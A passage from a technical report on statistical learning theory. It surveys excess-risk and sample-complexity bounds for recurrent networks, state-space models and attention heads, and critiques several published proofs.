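# Excess-risk guarantees for attention and recurrent sequence models

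## What an excess-risk guarantee says about a sequence model

A sequence model maps a list of tokens, such as words or sensor readings, to a prediction at one position or at every position. Most sequence models in use are recurrent networks, state-space models or transformers. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of prediction from samples, provides guarantees for all of them. An excess-risk guarantee bounds how far the learned predictor's expected loss on a new sequence can exceed a benchmark. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n training sequences. Solving the bound for n gives the sample complexity, the number of training sequences that suffices for a chosen excess.

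An excess-risk theorem might guarantee that a model's risk is within 0.1 of that of the best recurrent network with a thousand parameters. The model could still perform badly, because the theorem does not rule out that every such network does.

### The learning problem

The training data are n pairs, each with an input sequence x_1, …, x_T and a target. Every token x_t is a vector of d numbers. The pairs are independent draws from one distribution, but tokens within a sequence may depend on each other, as Chen, Li and Zhao (2019) state in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

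The loss can be measured at one position or at all of them. Chen and colleagues measure it at a single position t, where the prediction uses the first t tokens. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, average the squared error over all T positions. For training, they consider both a loss over all nT positions and a loss at one random position per sequence, and their upper bounds for the one-position loss carry over to the all-position loss.

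The risk R(f) of a predictor f is its expected loss on a new sequence, and its empirical risk R̂(f) is its average loss on the n training sequences. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. Within a class of predictors, such as all those an architecture can produce by varying its weights, the empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is the one with the lowest R̂. Much of the theory assumes that we can find the ERM, no matter how much computation it takes.

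### One step of each architecture

A recurrent network processes tokens in order and keeps a fixed-size vector h_t, the hidden state. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, with h_0 = 0,

h_t = σ(U h_{t-1} + W x_t), y_t = σ_y(V h_t).

U, W and V are trained matrices, and σ and σ_y are fixed functions that act on each entry, such as tanh.

A state-space model has no σ in the update:

h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, y_t = C h_t.

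*Sessa* (2026) describes both this linear form and the selective one, in which A, B and C at step t depend on the input so far. Mamba, a state-space architecture for language, uses the selective form. In every version, the output depends on earlier tokens only through h_t. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) makes this point about state-space models, and it also holds for the recurrent network above.

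An attention head has no such bottleneck. Its output at position i is a weighted average over the whole sequence,

o_i = Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j, where a_ij = exp(⟨W_Q x_i, W_K x_j⟩) / Σ_l exp(⟨W_Q x_i, W_K x_l⟩).

The weights a_ij come from a normalised exponential, called the softmax, so they are positive and add up to one. In a model that generates text, the sums run only over positions up to i. The formula doesn't account for the order of the tokens, so each x_j must also encode its position. A transformer layer runs H heads in parallel and then applies a small feedforward network at each position. A transformer stacks L such layers.

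All three architectures reuse their trained weights at every position. The recurrent network applies the same U, W and V at each step, and the head applies the same W_Q, W_K and W_V to every token. In a selective state-space model the matrix A changes from step to step, but the trained weights that compute it from the input stay the same. The number of parameters P therefore need not grow with T. P does grow with T in a transformer that learns a separate vector for each position. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues instead use fixed position codes whose dimension grows only like log T.

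### Where the excess comes from

Excess risk relative to the best possible predictor has three parts. Approximation error is the gap between that predictor's risk and the lowest risk in the class, and more data cannot reduce it. Estimation error comes from having only n sequences. Optimisation error comes from a training algorithm that does not reach the ERM. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses this split throughout, as does *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026).

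Estimation error yields to a short argument, which Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, set out. Let g be the best predictor in the class and f̂ the ERM. Then

R(f̂) − R(g) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R(g)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because f̂ has the lowest training loss. If the generalisation gap is at most ε in absolute value for every predictor in the class simultaneously, the first and last brackets are each at most ε, so the excess risk over the best predictor in the class is at most 2ε. If training ends at a predictor whose training loss is τ above the minimum, the bound becomes 2ε + τ. Many theorems assume τ is zero, and proofs about the output of an actual training run need further assumptions about the algorithm.

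Only two predictors appear in the formula, but the argument requires a small gap for every member of the class because one of the two, the ERM f̂, depends on all the training sequences. Its losses on them are therefore not independent, as Sutherland (2024) points out in the lecture notes *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*. A bound that covers the whole class covers f̂, whichever member it turns out to be. Bartlett and colleagues call bounding the whole class crude, but add that in many situations nobody can improve on it by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions. The other predictor, g, is fixed before anyone sees the data, so the last bracket is an ordinary sampling error and the law of large numbers applies to it. Averaged over training sets, that bracket is zero, and Jiao and colleagues use this to count the deviation once instead of twice.

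A larger class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. Taking all functions as the class fails. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a "no free lunch" theorem for yes/no prediction. For any learner whose sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors but the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. There are about a billion binary sequences of length 30, so the theorem applies even to a learner with 500 million examples.

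### A baseline that ignores the architecture

The simplest useful class is a finite one, with N predictors and losses between 0 and 1. The chance that one fixed predictor's training loss differs from its expected loss by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that this happens for any of the N predictors is at most the sum of their individual bounds, 2N exp(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

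Every network on a computer belongs to a finite class. With P parameters stored in b bits each, there are at most 2^(bP) settings of the weights, so a gap of at most ε for all of them needs no more than

n = (bP ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

sequences. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the discretization trick.

A recurrent network with 10-dimensional tokens, a 20-dimensional hidden state and 20 outputs has P = 1,000 weights: 400 in U, 200 in W and 400 in V. A pair of attention heads on 10-dimensional tokens also has 1,000 weights, with 300 in each head and 400 in an output matrix. With b = 16, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 555,000 sequences for either network, whether T is 10 or 10,000. With that many sequences, the ERM's risk is within 0.2 of the best in its class with 95% probability.

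The required sample size doesn't depend on sequence length because the argument treats a whole sequence as one example. An average of T losses between 0 and 1 is itself between 0 and 1, which is all Hoeffding's inequality requires. For a loss that ranges over an interval of width w, the sample size grows by a factor of w², so summing the losses over positions instead of averaging them, with the same ε, multiplies it by T². This increase reflects only the change in units, since an error of 0.1 on the total is a far stricter requirement than 0.1 per token. A theorem's dependence on T is therefore hard to interpret without checking how its loss is scaled.

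The baseline is a weak practical estimate. For a 100-megabyte network, which is small by current standards, Sutherland calculates a baseline of about 28 billion samples for an excess error of 0.2 at 50% confidence. The baseline also depends on the number format, and is four times as large for 64-bit weights as for 16-bit ones. Because it is only an upper bound, two architectures with the same baseline may need very different amounts of data.

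Still, it is a firm reference point. This count depends on neither sequence length nor architecture, so the question for the rest of the report is when either one changes the number of sequences needed for learning.

One route is through P. The baseline is the best network in the same class, and a class of fixed size may contain no good network once T is large. For example, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that on a retrieval task, transformers with enough heads need a number of samples almost independent of T, while recurrent networks need a number that grows like a power of T. Part of their proof is a lower bound on how many parameters a recurrent network needs to represent the task at all. The other route is through finer measures of capacity than a count of bits.

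### Three measures of capacity

Sutherland points out that the baseline argument is wasteful. If one weight changes by 0.00001, the argument treats the result as a new predictor with a separate chance of failure, although its errors are almost the same. A covering number avoids counting such near-duplicates separately. It is the smallest number of predictors needed to put every member of the class within distance ε of one of them, where distance usually means the largest difference in output, over all inputs or over those in the sample. Its logarithm replaces ln N in the bound, which gains a small rounding term.

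The usual way to construct a cover for a network is to place a grid on its weights. Suppose each of the P weights lies between −B and B, and that moving every weight by at most η changes the output by at most Λη. Jiao and colleagues show that the logarithm of the covering number is then at most P ln(2BΛ/ε + 1). This bound no longer depends on the number of bits, but it does depend on the sensitivity Λ.

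Sequence length can enter the bound through Λ. A recurrent network applies U at every step, so a small change in U acts T times, and each later step may enlarge the effects of the earlier ones. If every step multiplies a disturbance by a factor a > 1, then Λ grows roughly like a^T, and the logarithm of the cover size grows roughly like P T ln a. For a = 1.1 and T = 200, T ln a is about 19, while the corresponding baseline term is about 11 (16 ln 2) per 16-bit weight. The baseline therefore gives the better bound for weights stored at that precision, and the growth with T comes from the method of proof. If each step shrinks disturbances, Λ stays bounded. A softmax head takes an average, so if tokens have bounded size, a longer sequence does not by itself make the output more sensitive to the weights.

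Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. To compute it, we attach a random sign, +1 or −1, to each training sequence, find the highest correlation between the signs and the losses of any predictor in the class, and average it over signs and samples. The result is about 1/√n for a single predictor, by chance, and 1 for a class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce any pattern of signs. For losses between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues show that the expected value of the largest gap in the class is at most twice the Rademacher complexity and at least half of it minus a term of order 1/√n. Covering numbers can be used to bound Rademacher complexity because a finite class of N such losses has complexity at most √(2 ln(2N)/n), and a standard argument called chaining extends this to infinite classes by summing over finer and finer covers.

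The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, applies to yes/no predictors. It is the largest number v for which some set of v inputs can be labelled in all 2^v ways by predictors in the class. For example, the class of rules "yes if x is below a" on the real line is infinite but has v = 1, because a single point can receive either label, but the larger of two points can never be the only "yes". For a sequence model, each input is an entire sequence, and whether v grows with T depends on the architecture. Finite precision also limits v to at most bP, because labelling v sequences in all ways takes at least 2^v different predictors and the class contains at most 2^(bP).

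VC dimension also gives a lower bound, whereas covering arguments of the kind above show only that a certain n suffices. According to Bartlett and colleagues, ERM has excess risk of order at most √(v/n) for any distribution, and for every method that picks a predictor from the class, there is some distribution on which the excess risk is at least of that order.

### Slow and fast rates

Halving the excess risk takes four times the data at the slow rate, 1/√n, but only twice the data at the fast rate, 1/n. The baseline has ε² in the denominator, so it has the slow rate.

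A faster rate requires an assumption about variance. Let the excess loss of f be its loss on a random sequence minus that of the best predictor. The condition is that the mean square of the excess loss is at most a constant times its mean. Predictors close to the best then have nearly the same loss as the best on almost every sequence, and a modest sample is enough to rank them. Jiao and colleagues show that this condition, with a bounded and suitably smooth loss, yields the fast rate. Their proof replaces the decomposition above with one that contains twice the approximation error. The Hölder-class transformer paper adopts the same form of statistical error. Squared loss with bounded outputs and targets satisfies the condition when the benchmark is the best of all predictors.

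The condition also holds when some member of the class has zero loss. In that case, a predictor with risk above ε makes no errors on n sequences with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below exp(−εn), so ln(N/δ)/ε sequences suffice for the ERM to have risk at most ε. For the thousand-parameter networks above and a risk of 0.2, that is about 55,500 sequences instead of 555,000. This reduction comes entirely from the assumption about the data, since the architecture and sequence length are unchanged. Comparing two theorems is therefore of little use if only one of them assumes a perfect predictor.

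### Three questions about length

"Does the bound depend on sequence length?" can mean several things, and papers do not always keep them apart.

It can mean that training and test sequences both have length T, and the question is how the necessary n changes as T increases. A bound is length-independent if the n it requires does not change with T. The finite-precision baseline is length-independent for fixed P, and the retrieval result of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues addresses the same question without fixing the network's size.

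The baseline guarantee allows any dependence among the tokens within a sequence, but it counts n sequences of length T as only n examples, not nT. Much better bounds are sometimes possible. *Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies linear least-squares regression on n independent sequences of dependent d-dimensional tokens. Once n is at least of order d, the worst-case error is of order d/(nT), as if all nT tokens were independent. The sequences need not be long or strictly stable, but they must satisfy conditions that rule out degenerate cases. This result does not automatically transfer from linear regression to deep networks.

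Dependence *between* training examples is harder to handle. In 2019, Chen and colleagues described it as a largely open problem for recurrent networks. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) covers a mild form for transformers, in which examples far apart in the series are nearly independent. The excess risk then includes a dependence error. Choosing a wider spacing k reduces this error but increases the bound on the generalisation error in proportion to k.

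Length generalisation, accuracy on sequences longer than any in training, is a different problem. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues describe its connection to their own bounds as intuitive, and it cannot be more than that without further assumptions. For example, two predictors can agree on every sequence of up to T tokens and disagree on all longer ones. They have the same training loss and the same risk at length T, so no number of training sequences of that length is enough to identify the one that is right at T + 1.

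## Recurrent networks and state-space models: bounds from the stability of the hidden state

As in the sketch of covering numbers, a recurrent network's capacity depends on whether its repeated updates shrink or enlarge a small disturbance. Chen and colleagues formalized this in a theorem for the recurrent network described above, with tanh as σ. Earlier work had bounded the VC dimension of recurrent networks.

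### From weights to outputs, one update at a time

Suppose every token has Euclidean length at most 1. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the class contains all networks whose matrices U, W and V have spectral norms of at most a, B_W and B_V. Now feed the same sequence to two networks in the class, with weights (U, W, V) and (U′, W′, V′). Since tanh never increases the distance between two points, one update gives

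‖h_t − h′_t‖ ≤ a ‖h_{t−1} − h′_{t−1}‖ + ‖h_{t−1}‖ ‖U − U′‖ + ‖W − W′‖.

The term with a is the old discrepancy, stretched by one more update. The rest is new discrepancy, which the differing weights add at every step. After T updates, whatever entered at the last step counts once, whatever entered a step earlier counts a times, and so on. The total therefore involves the growth factor

G = 1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1).

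G is at most 1/(1 − a) when a < 1, equals T when a = 1, and grows exponentially with T when a > 1. A change of size η in W moves the last hidden state by at most Gη. The bound for a change of the same size in U is T·B_W times as large, because the effect of that change at each step is proportional to the norm of the hidden state, which also accumulates over the steps.

A grid on the three matrices now yields a cover. Chen and colleagues show that at most

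(1 + 6c P^(1/4) T G / ε)^(3P)

networks are enough to come within ε of every network in the class, on every sequence, where c is a product of the norm limits. Only the logarithm of this number enters the bound. It grows like P ln T if a is at most 1 and like P T ln a if a is larger.

The last step is chaining, which makes the bound depend on the range of the outputs, because larger outputs can correlate more strongly with random signs. That range is B_V times the length of the last hidden state. The updates limit this length to B_W G, and tanh also limits it by keeping every entry between −1 and 1. Chen and colleagues use P^(1/4) for the tanh limit and write λ for the smaller of the two limits.

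Their theorem is about classification at position T, with one score per class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The ramp loss is 1 for a negative margin and 0 for a margin above γ, with a straight line in between, so its average is never below the error rate. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

error rate ≤ training ramp loss + C · B_V λ √(P ln(P^(1/4) T G √n)) / (γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

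where C is a numerical constant. In particular, the error rate of the ERM for the ramp loss exceeds the lowest ramp risk in the class by at most the last two terms plus an ordinary sampling error.

### Three regimes

Chen and colleagues compare their bound with one that Zhang, Lei and Dhillon published in 2018. The table gives the order of both bounds for B_W = B_V = 1, omitting logarithmic factors and a common factor of 1/(γ√n).

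| Limit a on the spectral norm of U | 2019 bound | 2018 bound |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | √P | √P · T² |
| exactly 1 | √P · T | √P · T² |
| above 1 | P^(3/4) · √T | √P · T² · a^T |

The newer proof removes the exponential in the bottom row by using the fact that tanh keeps the hidden state bounded. The √T that replaces it comes from the G inside the logarithm. The bound in the middle row is too loose for long sequences, because the cap on λ applies there as well and stops the growth once T reaches P^(1/4).

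The bottom row may be the one that applies in practice. Chen and colleagues trained a network with 128 hidden units on Wikipedia text, with T = 56, and measured a spectral norm of 2.68 for U, which makes a^T about 10^24. They also prove two bounds based on other matrix norms, which can be smaller if the weight matrices are close to low rank and a is at most 1. Both grow exponentially with T when a is greater than 1.

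Suppose the tokens, the hidden state and the output all have dimension 100, so that P = 30,000, and let T = 100 and γ = B_W = B_V = 1. Then G is 10 for a = 0.9, 100 for a = 1 and about 138,000 for a = 1.1. The cap P^(1/4) is about 13.2, so λ is 10 for a = 0.9 and 13.2 for the other two values. (A vector of 100 entries between −1 and 1 has length at most 10, so the cap could have been 10.) The leading term, √P λ/√n, falls below 1 when n exceeds Pλ², which is 3 million sequences for a = 0.9 and 5.2 million for a = 1 and a = 1.1. With fewer sequences, the bound is uninformative because an error rate is always at most 1.

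These figures leave out the logarithm and the constants. With the constants from the proof, the required n is of the order of 10^12.

Counting bits gives a far better guarantee here. For these 30,000 weights at 16 bits each, about 17 million sequences are enough for the baseline formula to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, whatever the spectral norm.

Much of the difference comes from the order of the steps in the proof, which applies chaining to the raw scores, with range λ, and introduces the ramp loss only afterwards. The ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, so if we cover the losses directly, using the same cover for the networks, λ no longer multiplies the bound, and T and G remain only inside the logarithm. A gap of 0.1 then requires about 280 million sequences for a = 0.9 and 460 million for a = 1.1. That is still more than the baseline, but expansion now requires about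 60% more data instead of making the bound useless. The version multiplied by λ is better only when the scores are small compared with the margin γ.

### Forgetting and capacity

When a < 1, the bound for the class is nearly independent of T because the effect of early tokens on the hidden state fades. Suppose two sequences of 100 tokens differ only in the first token. With a = 0.9, the remaining 99 updates shrink the difference in the hidden state to at most 0.00003 of its original size. In the example above, the first token therefore cannot be recovered to any useful precision from the output of any network in the class.

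Larger weights elsewhere can compensate, but they increase the bound. For the first token to move the output by 1, the product of B_V and the smaller of B_W and 10 must be at least about 17,000. The factor B_V λ in the theorem, which was 10 before, is then at least that large. So the bound again depends on length, through the norm of V. With the direct cover the increase is smaller, because the norms enter only through their logarithm, but it still grows in proportion to T.

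Strong contraction keeps the estimation part of the excess risk low but can leave a large approximation error. Chen and colleagues also note that a above 1 amplifies the hidden state and worsens the bound. They see this as one reason why constraints such as an orthogonal U, which has a = 1, help in experiments. A small excess over 1 does little harm, since G is still less than 2T when a = 1 + 1/T.

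### What gates change

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a second vector, the cell c_t, and controls it with gates:

c_t = g_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + r_t ⊙ tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t−1}), h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t).

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gates g_t, r_t and o_t have entries between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token and the previous hidden state. In the LSTM theorem of Chen and colleagues, the place of a in λ goes to the largest value over time of

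max(g_t) + ‖U_c‖ · max(r_t) · max(o_t),

where each maximum runs over the entries of the gate. Suppose ‖U_c‖ = 1.5 and no gate ever opens beyond 0.5. The factor is then 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.875, so the cell contracts, while an ungated network with the same norm could expand.

I don't think this proves that LSTMs need less data. The factor depends on gate values, which depend on the weights and the input, so the norm limits alone don't determine it in advance. Without an extra assumption, the gates can be arbitrarily close to 1 and the factor arbitrarily close to 1 + ‖U_c‖, which is no better than for an ungated network. An LSTM that stores something for a long time also needs an entry of g_t close to 1, and that alone brings the factor close to 1. The proof also has gaps, because it relies on the matrix U_o, which feeds the gate o_t, being "usually small" and treats the entries of the cell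 as if they never exceeded 1, though the stated assumptions guarantee neither.

### A rate of 1/n that does not hold as printed

Cheng, Huang and Ma (2024) relax some of these conditions in *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They allow σ to be unbounded, so the theory covers ReLU, max(0, x). The loss can be any bounded function whose change is at most proportional to the change in the network's output. They limit the Frobenius norms of the weights (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is convenient because practitioners often penalise these norms in training. The bound improves if the spectral norm of U also has a known limit.

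Cheng and colleagues report a Rademacher complexity of order log(n)/n for the whole class, whereas earlier work gives 1/√n. The faster rate cannot be right for a fixed class and tokens of fixed size. If one network in the class has loss 0 and another has loss 1 on every training sequence, the larger of their losses' correlations with random signs averages about 0.4/√n, because the average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n away from zero. Adding more networks to the class can only raise this value.

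The missing factor of √n seems to arise because the proof uses two different distances between predictors. The chaining lemma uses the root of the summed squares of their differences over all n training sequences, while the cover uses their difference on a single input. A cover with accuracy ε on every input has accuracy only ε√n in the summed distance. Since the logarithm of the cover's size grows like 1/ε², the correction multiplies the final bound by √n and gives log(n)/√n. One could instead read the paper's limit on the token norm as a limit for the whole sample stacked together, as a √n in one of its corollaries suggests, but then the limit grows like √n and the rate is the same.

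Chen and colleagues use the same lemma with the same mismatch. It is harmless in their case because the logarithm of their cover's size depends on ε only through ln(1/ε), which the correction makes somewhat larger.

Cheng and colleagues also compute their bound for trained networks on three text datasets: Penn Treebank (newspaper text), the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. The networks have 32 to 128 hidden units and read 10 to 40 words. The tightest competing bound is on average 13.80% larger than theirs for tanh and 3.01% larger for ReLU, which they test only on Penn Treebank. This comparison has several problems.

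If the token norm refers to a single sequence, the corrected bound is larger by a factor of √n, between 152 and 305 for these samples, and the ranking reverses. The comparison also uses one of Chen and colleagues' two secondary bounds, which are exponential in T for a above 1, and omits their main theorem, which gave a much smaller bound in their own experiment. The smallest value in the comparison is 8.42, but the ramp loss never exceeds 1, so all of these bounds are vacuous and a lead of a few percent has little practical meaning.

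In the second half of the paper, Cheng and colleagues state an excess risk of order 1/n under a Bernstein condition, a version of the variance condition behind fast rates. The condition requires the mean squared distance between the outputs of f and those of the best network in the class to be at most a constant times the excess risk of f. The network need not be the exact ERM, but its training loss must be close enough to the minimum.

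As printed, the proof does not establish this rate either. It bounds the capacity of a small ball around the best network by chaining down to a finest scale α, but omits the error that remains at that scale. To make this error negligible, α must shrink as n grows. Since the final bound has α in the denominator, the bound then no longer decreases at the rate 1/n.

There is another problem with the claim that cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a class or a word, satisfies the condition. The argument works only if the loss curves upwards in every direction, but it is always flat in one, because adding the same constant to all scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Requiring the scores to sum to zero would remove this flat direction. The argument also requires either a convex class of predictors, which recurrent networks do not form, or a benchmark that is the best of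 all predictors.

The bound that holds for unbounded activations has the slow rate log(n)/√n instead of log(n)/n. A fast rate also holds under the Bernstein condition, because the cover of Chen and colleagues is small enough for the standard argument. For bounded losses, this argument gives an excess risk of order P(ln n + T ln a)/n when a is above 1, and P ln(nT)/n otherwise.

### State-space models

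In a state-space model the update h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t is linear. No tanh caps the state, so the bound depends entirely on the matrix A. Because the update is linear, a token that arrived k steps ago contributes C A^k B x_{t−k} to the output. The model is stable if all eigenvalues of A have absolute value below 1, which makes A^k go to zero. This is a weaker requirement than a spectral norm below 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral norm above 10, but its powers go to zero because both eigenvalues are 0.5.

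*Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures* (Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy, 2024) builds its bound on this. Its models consist of a linear encoder, L blocks, an average over positions and a linear decoder, in that order. Each block has a stable state-space model, a nonlinear function applied to each position separately, and possibly a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. Architectures such as S4, S5 and LRU have this form, and their parametrisations keep A stable.

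The bound depends on the size of each linear part through a system norm, which limits how much the model can amplify a whole sequence. Rácz and colleagues use two norms. The first is the sum of the absolute sizes of all the terms C A^k B, and the second is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a state with a single entry, A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, the first norm is 10, the same as the growth factor G of the recurrent network with a = 0.9, and the second is about 2.3.

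The proof then follows random signs through the layers. Give every training sequence a random sign and average the signed sequences. For a single fixed layer that is linear, the average of the outputs is the layer applied to the average of the inputs, so its size grows at most by the layer's norm. Rácz and colleagues prove a similar inequality for each kind of layer, with some factor μ and an additive term c/√n, and they take the worst case over all allowed weights. They call this property a Rademacher contraction, although μ may well exceed 1. If one layer has constants (μ₁, c₁) and the next has (μ₂, c₂), the two together have (μ₁μ₂, μ₂c₁ + c₂). Repeating this through the network gives a generalisation gap of order μE/√n, plus terms from the biases and from sampling. E is a limit on the norm of the input sequence, and

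μ ≤ ‖encoder‖ · ‖decoder‖ · Π_i (μ_i S + α_i),

where the product runs over the L blocks, S is the limit on the system norms, μ_i is the factor of the nonlinear function and α_i the weight of the skip connection.

Neither T nor the number of parameters appears in this expression, but depth does, and it can greatly increase the required n. With S = 10 and μ_i = α_i = 1, each block contributes a factor of 11, so four blocks contribute 14,641. The required n grows with the square of this product, which is about 214 million. For the gated nonlinearity that Rácz and colleagues take from S5, μ_i alone is at least 16.

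The theorem is length-independent only if the Euclidean norm of the entire sequence, which E limits, stays fixed as T grows. A sequence of T tokens of norm 1 has norm √T, so for ordinary token sequences E grows like √T and the required n grows in proportion to T.

The same proof can give a tighter bound than the theorem states. The contraction inequality also holds if we measure a sequence by its largest entry and use the sum of absolute sizes as the system norm. For dT entries of size at most 1, the largest entry of the randomly signed average is at most about √(2 ln(2dT)/n), so the bound grows like √(ln T) instead of √T. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, the factor √(2 ln(2dT)) is about 5, compared with 100 for √T.

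### Putting the data into the bound

Bounds based only on the input's norm ignore where in the sequence the information sits. *From Generalization Analysis to Optimization Designs for State Space Models* (Liu and Li, 2024) illustrates this with a sequence whose length is doubled by adding zeros, either before or after it. Both versions have the same norm, so a norm-based bound is the same for both. But when the zeros come last, a stable model's hidden state has lost most of the content by the end. If its memory decays like exp(−0.1s) after a time s, then 100 units of zeros at the end multiply the output by exp(−10), or about 0.00005. All models in the class then have nearly the same output, close to zero, so they have almost no capacity to overfit.

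Liu and Li work with a single linear layer in continuous time, whose output at the end is ∫ρ(T − s) x(s) ds. The kernel ρ(s) = C exp(As) B is the weight on an input that arrived a time s ago. Their capacity measure is

ψ = sup ∫ |ρ(T − s)| · sd(s) ds + sup |∫ ρ(T − s) · mean(s) ds|,

where mean(s) and sd(s) are the mean and standard deviation of the data at time s, and each supremum runs over all models in the class. For squared loss, the generalisation gap is at most of order (ψ + 1)² log^(3/2)(Tn/δ)/√n. If the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 throughout, a kernel exp(−0.1s) gives a ψ of at most 10, the counterpart of G once more. Zeros at the end make ψ tiny, while zeros at the beginning leave it as it was.

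The theorem assumes that the targets lie between −1 and 1 and that the standardised data vary smoothly over time and rarely take extreme values. The bound still depends on length through the logarithm. Liu and Li present the result as an account of temporal dependence, which slightly overstates it, because the measure ψ includes the variance at each time but no correlation between different times. It reflects when the data vary and how that timing matches the model's memory. Because users can estimate ψ from the training data, Liu and Li also use it to rescale the initial weights and to define a penalty during training.

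### Selective models

In a selective model such as Mamba, the rate of forgetting depends on the input, so there is no fixed matrix A whose powers we can sum. Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, study these models as filters. They train the model on trajectories from many dynamical systems, then use it to predict the next output of a new system from that system's past outputs.

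In their version of the architecture, A is a diagonal matrix with negative entries, and step t multiplies the state by exp(Δ_t A). The step size is Δ_t = ln(1 + exp(p + q·y_t)), where y_t is the current input and p and q are trained. Since Δ_t is always positive, this multiplication always shrinks the state, but when q·y_t is strongly negative, Δ_t is close to zero and the state barely shrinks.

Stability therefore requires a limit on the inputs. If no input is longer than ȳ, every step shrinks the state at least by a factor

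α = exp(−m · ln(1 + exp(p − ‖q‖ȳ))),

where −m is the entry of A closest to zero. Tang and colleagues use this to prove that the model is robust. Suppose the noise in the observed system changes at a single time τ. The expected loss at a later time t then changes by at most a constant times (t − τ)^5 · max(α, ρ)^(t−τ), where ρ < 1 is the rate at which the observed system itself forgets. An argument from earlier work on transformers leads from such robustness to a generalisation bound, relative to the best selective model in the class. Since the model has no context window, Tang and colleagues point out, a guarantee of this kind does not stop at a maximum length, whereas guarantees for transformers do not automatically carry over to a sliding window.

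The usefulness of the robustness bound depends heavily on ȳ. Let m = 1, p = 0 and ‖q‖ = 1, and suppose the observed system forgets faster than the model. For inputs of norm at most 1, α is 0.73, and the bound on the effect of a disturbance begins to fall after about 16 steps. For inputs of norm up to 5, α is 0.993, and the bound begins to fall only after about 745 steps.

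## Attention: bounds from the norms of the weights

Bounds for an attention head depend on the softmax average, whereas those for recurrent models depend on how fast the influence of earlier inputs on the hidden state decays. As noted in the sketch of covering numbers, adding terms to the softmax average does not make it more sensitive.

### Why a longer average is not more sensitive

Suppose a change in the trained weights moves every score ⟨W_Q x_i, W_K x_j⟩ by at most ε. Each exponential in the softmax then changes by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and so does their sum. Every attention weight therefore changes by a factor between e^(−2ε) and e^(2ε). Because the attention weights sum to one, their absolute changes sum to at most e^(2ε) − 1, which is about 2ε for small ε. This bound does not depend on the number of positions. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention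 Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) prove a bound of exactly 2ε by bounding the derivative of the softmax.

If every score changes by 0.01 and the vectors W_V x_j have length at most 1, the head's output changes by at most 0.02. In a plain sum over T positions, small changes at each position could add up to a change T times as large.

The output also changes when W_V does. Let v be a limit on the spectral norm of W_V, and let all tokens have length at most 1. The outputs of two heads then differ by at most

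2v · max_j |score_j − score′_j| + max_j ‖(W_V − W′_V) x_j‖.

Both terms contain a maximum over positions, not a sum, and this keeps the factor T out of everything that follows.

### A cover for one head

To cover a class of heads, it is enough to cover the scores and the vectors W_V x_j, each to a fixed accuracy at every token in the sample. There are nT such tokens, and T enters the proof of Edelman and colleagues only through this number. They use a cover for linear functions that Tong Zhang constructed in 2002, whose logarithm grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. For one head, the logarithm of the cover's size is at most of order

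d² · (b_V^(2/3) + (b_QK v)^(2/3))³ · ln(nT) / ε²,

where W_QK is the product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K, and b_QK and b_V limit the lengths of the columns of W_QK and W_V. The powers of 2/3 come from dividing the error ε between the two covers as cheaply as possible.

Chaining turns this into a generalisation gap of order √(C ln(nT)/n) · ln n, where C combines the norms and d². With a million training sequences, increasing T from 100 to 10,000 raises ln(nT) from 18.4 to 23.0, so the model requires about 25% more data for the same gap. The result requires fixed position codes. Edelman and colleagues note that if the model learns a separate vector for each position, the logarithm of the cover's size could grow linearly with T.

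### Covering the matrix instead of the tokens

The remaining ln T comes from checking the cover token by token. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) removes it by covering the matrices themselves. If two matrices differ by at most ε in spectral norm, their products with any token of norm 1 differ by at most ε, so the number of tokens no longer matters.

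Their construction relies on a sampling argument by Bernard Maurey. Suppose the absolute values of the entries of W add up to at most b. Then W is a weighted average of the zero matrix and matrices that have a single non-zero entry, equal to b or −b. Draw m of these at random, with the weights as probabilities, and average them. The typical distance between this average and W, in Frobenius norm, is at most b/√m, so at least one draw comes that close. For a d × d matrix there are at most (2d² + 1)^m draws. Setting m = b²/ε² gives a cover whose size has logarithm

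(b²/ε²) · ln(2d² + 1).

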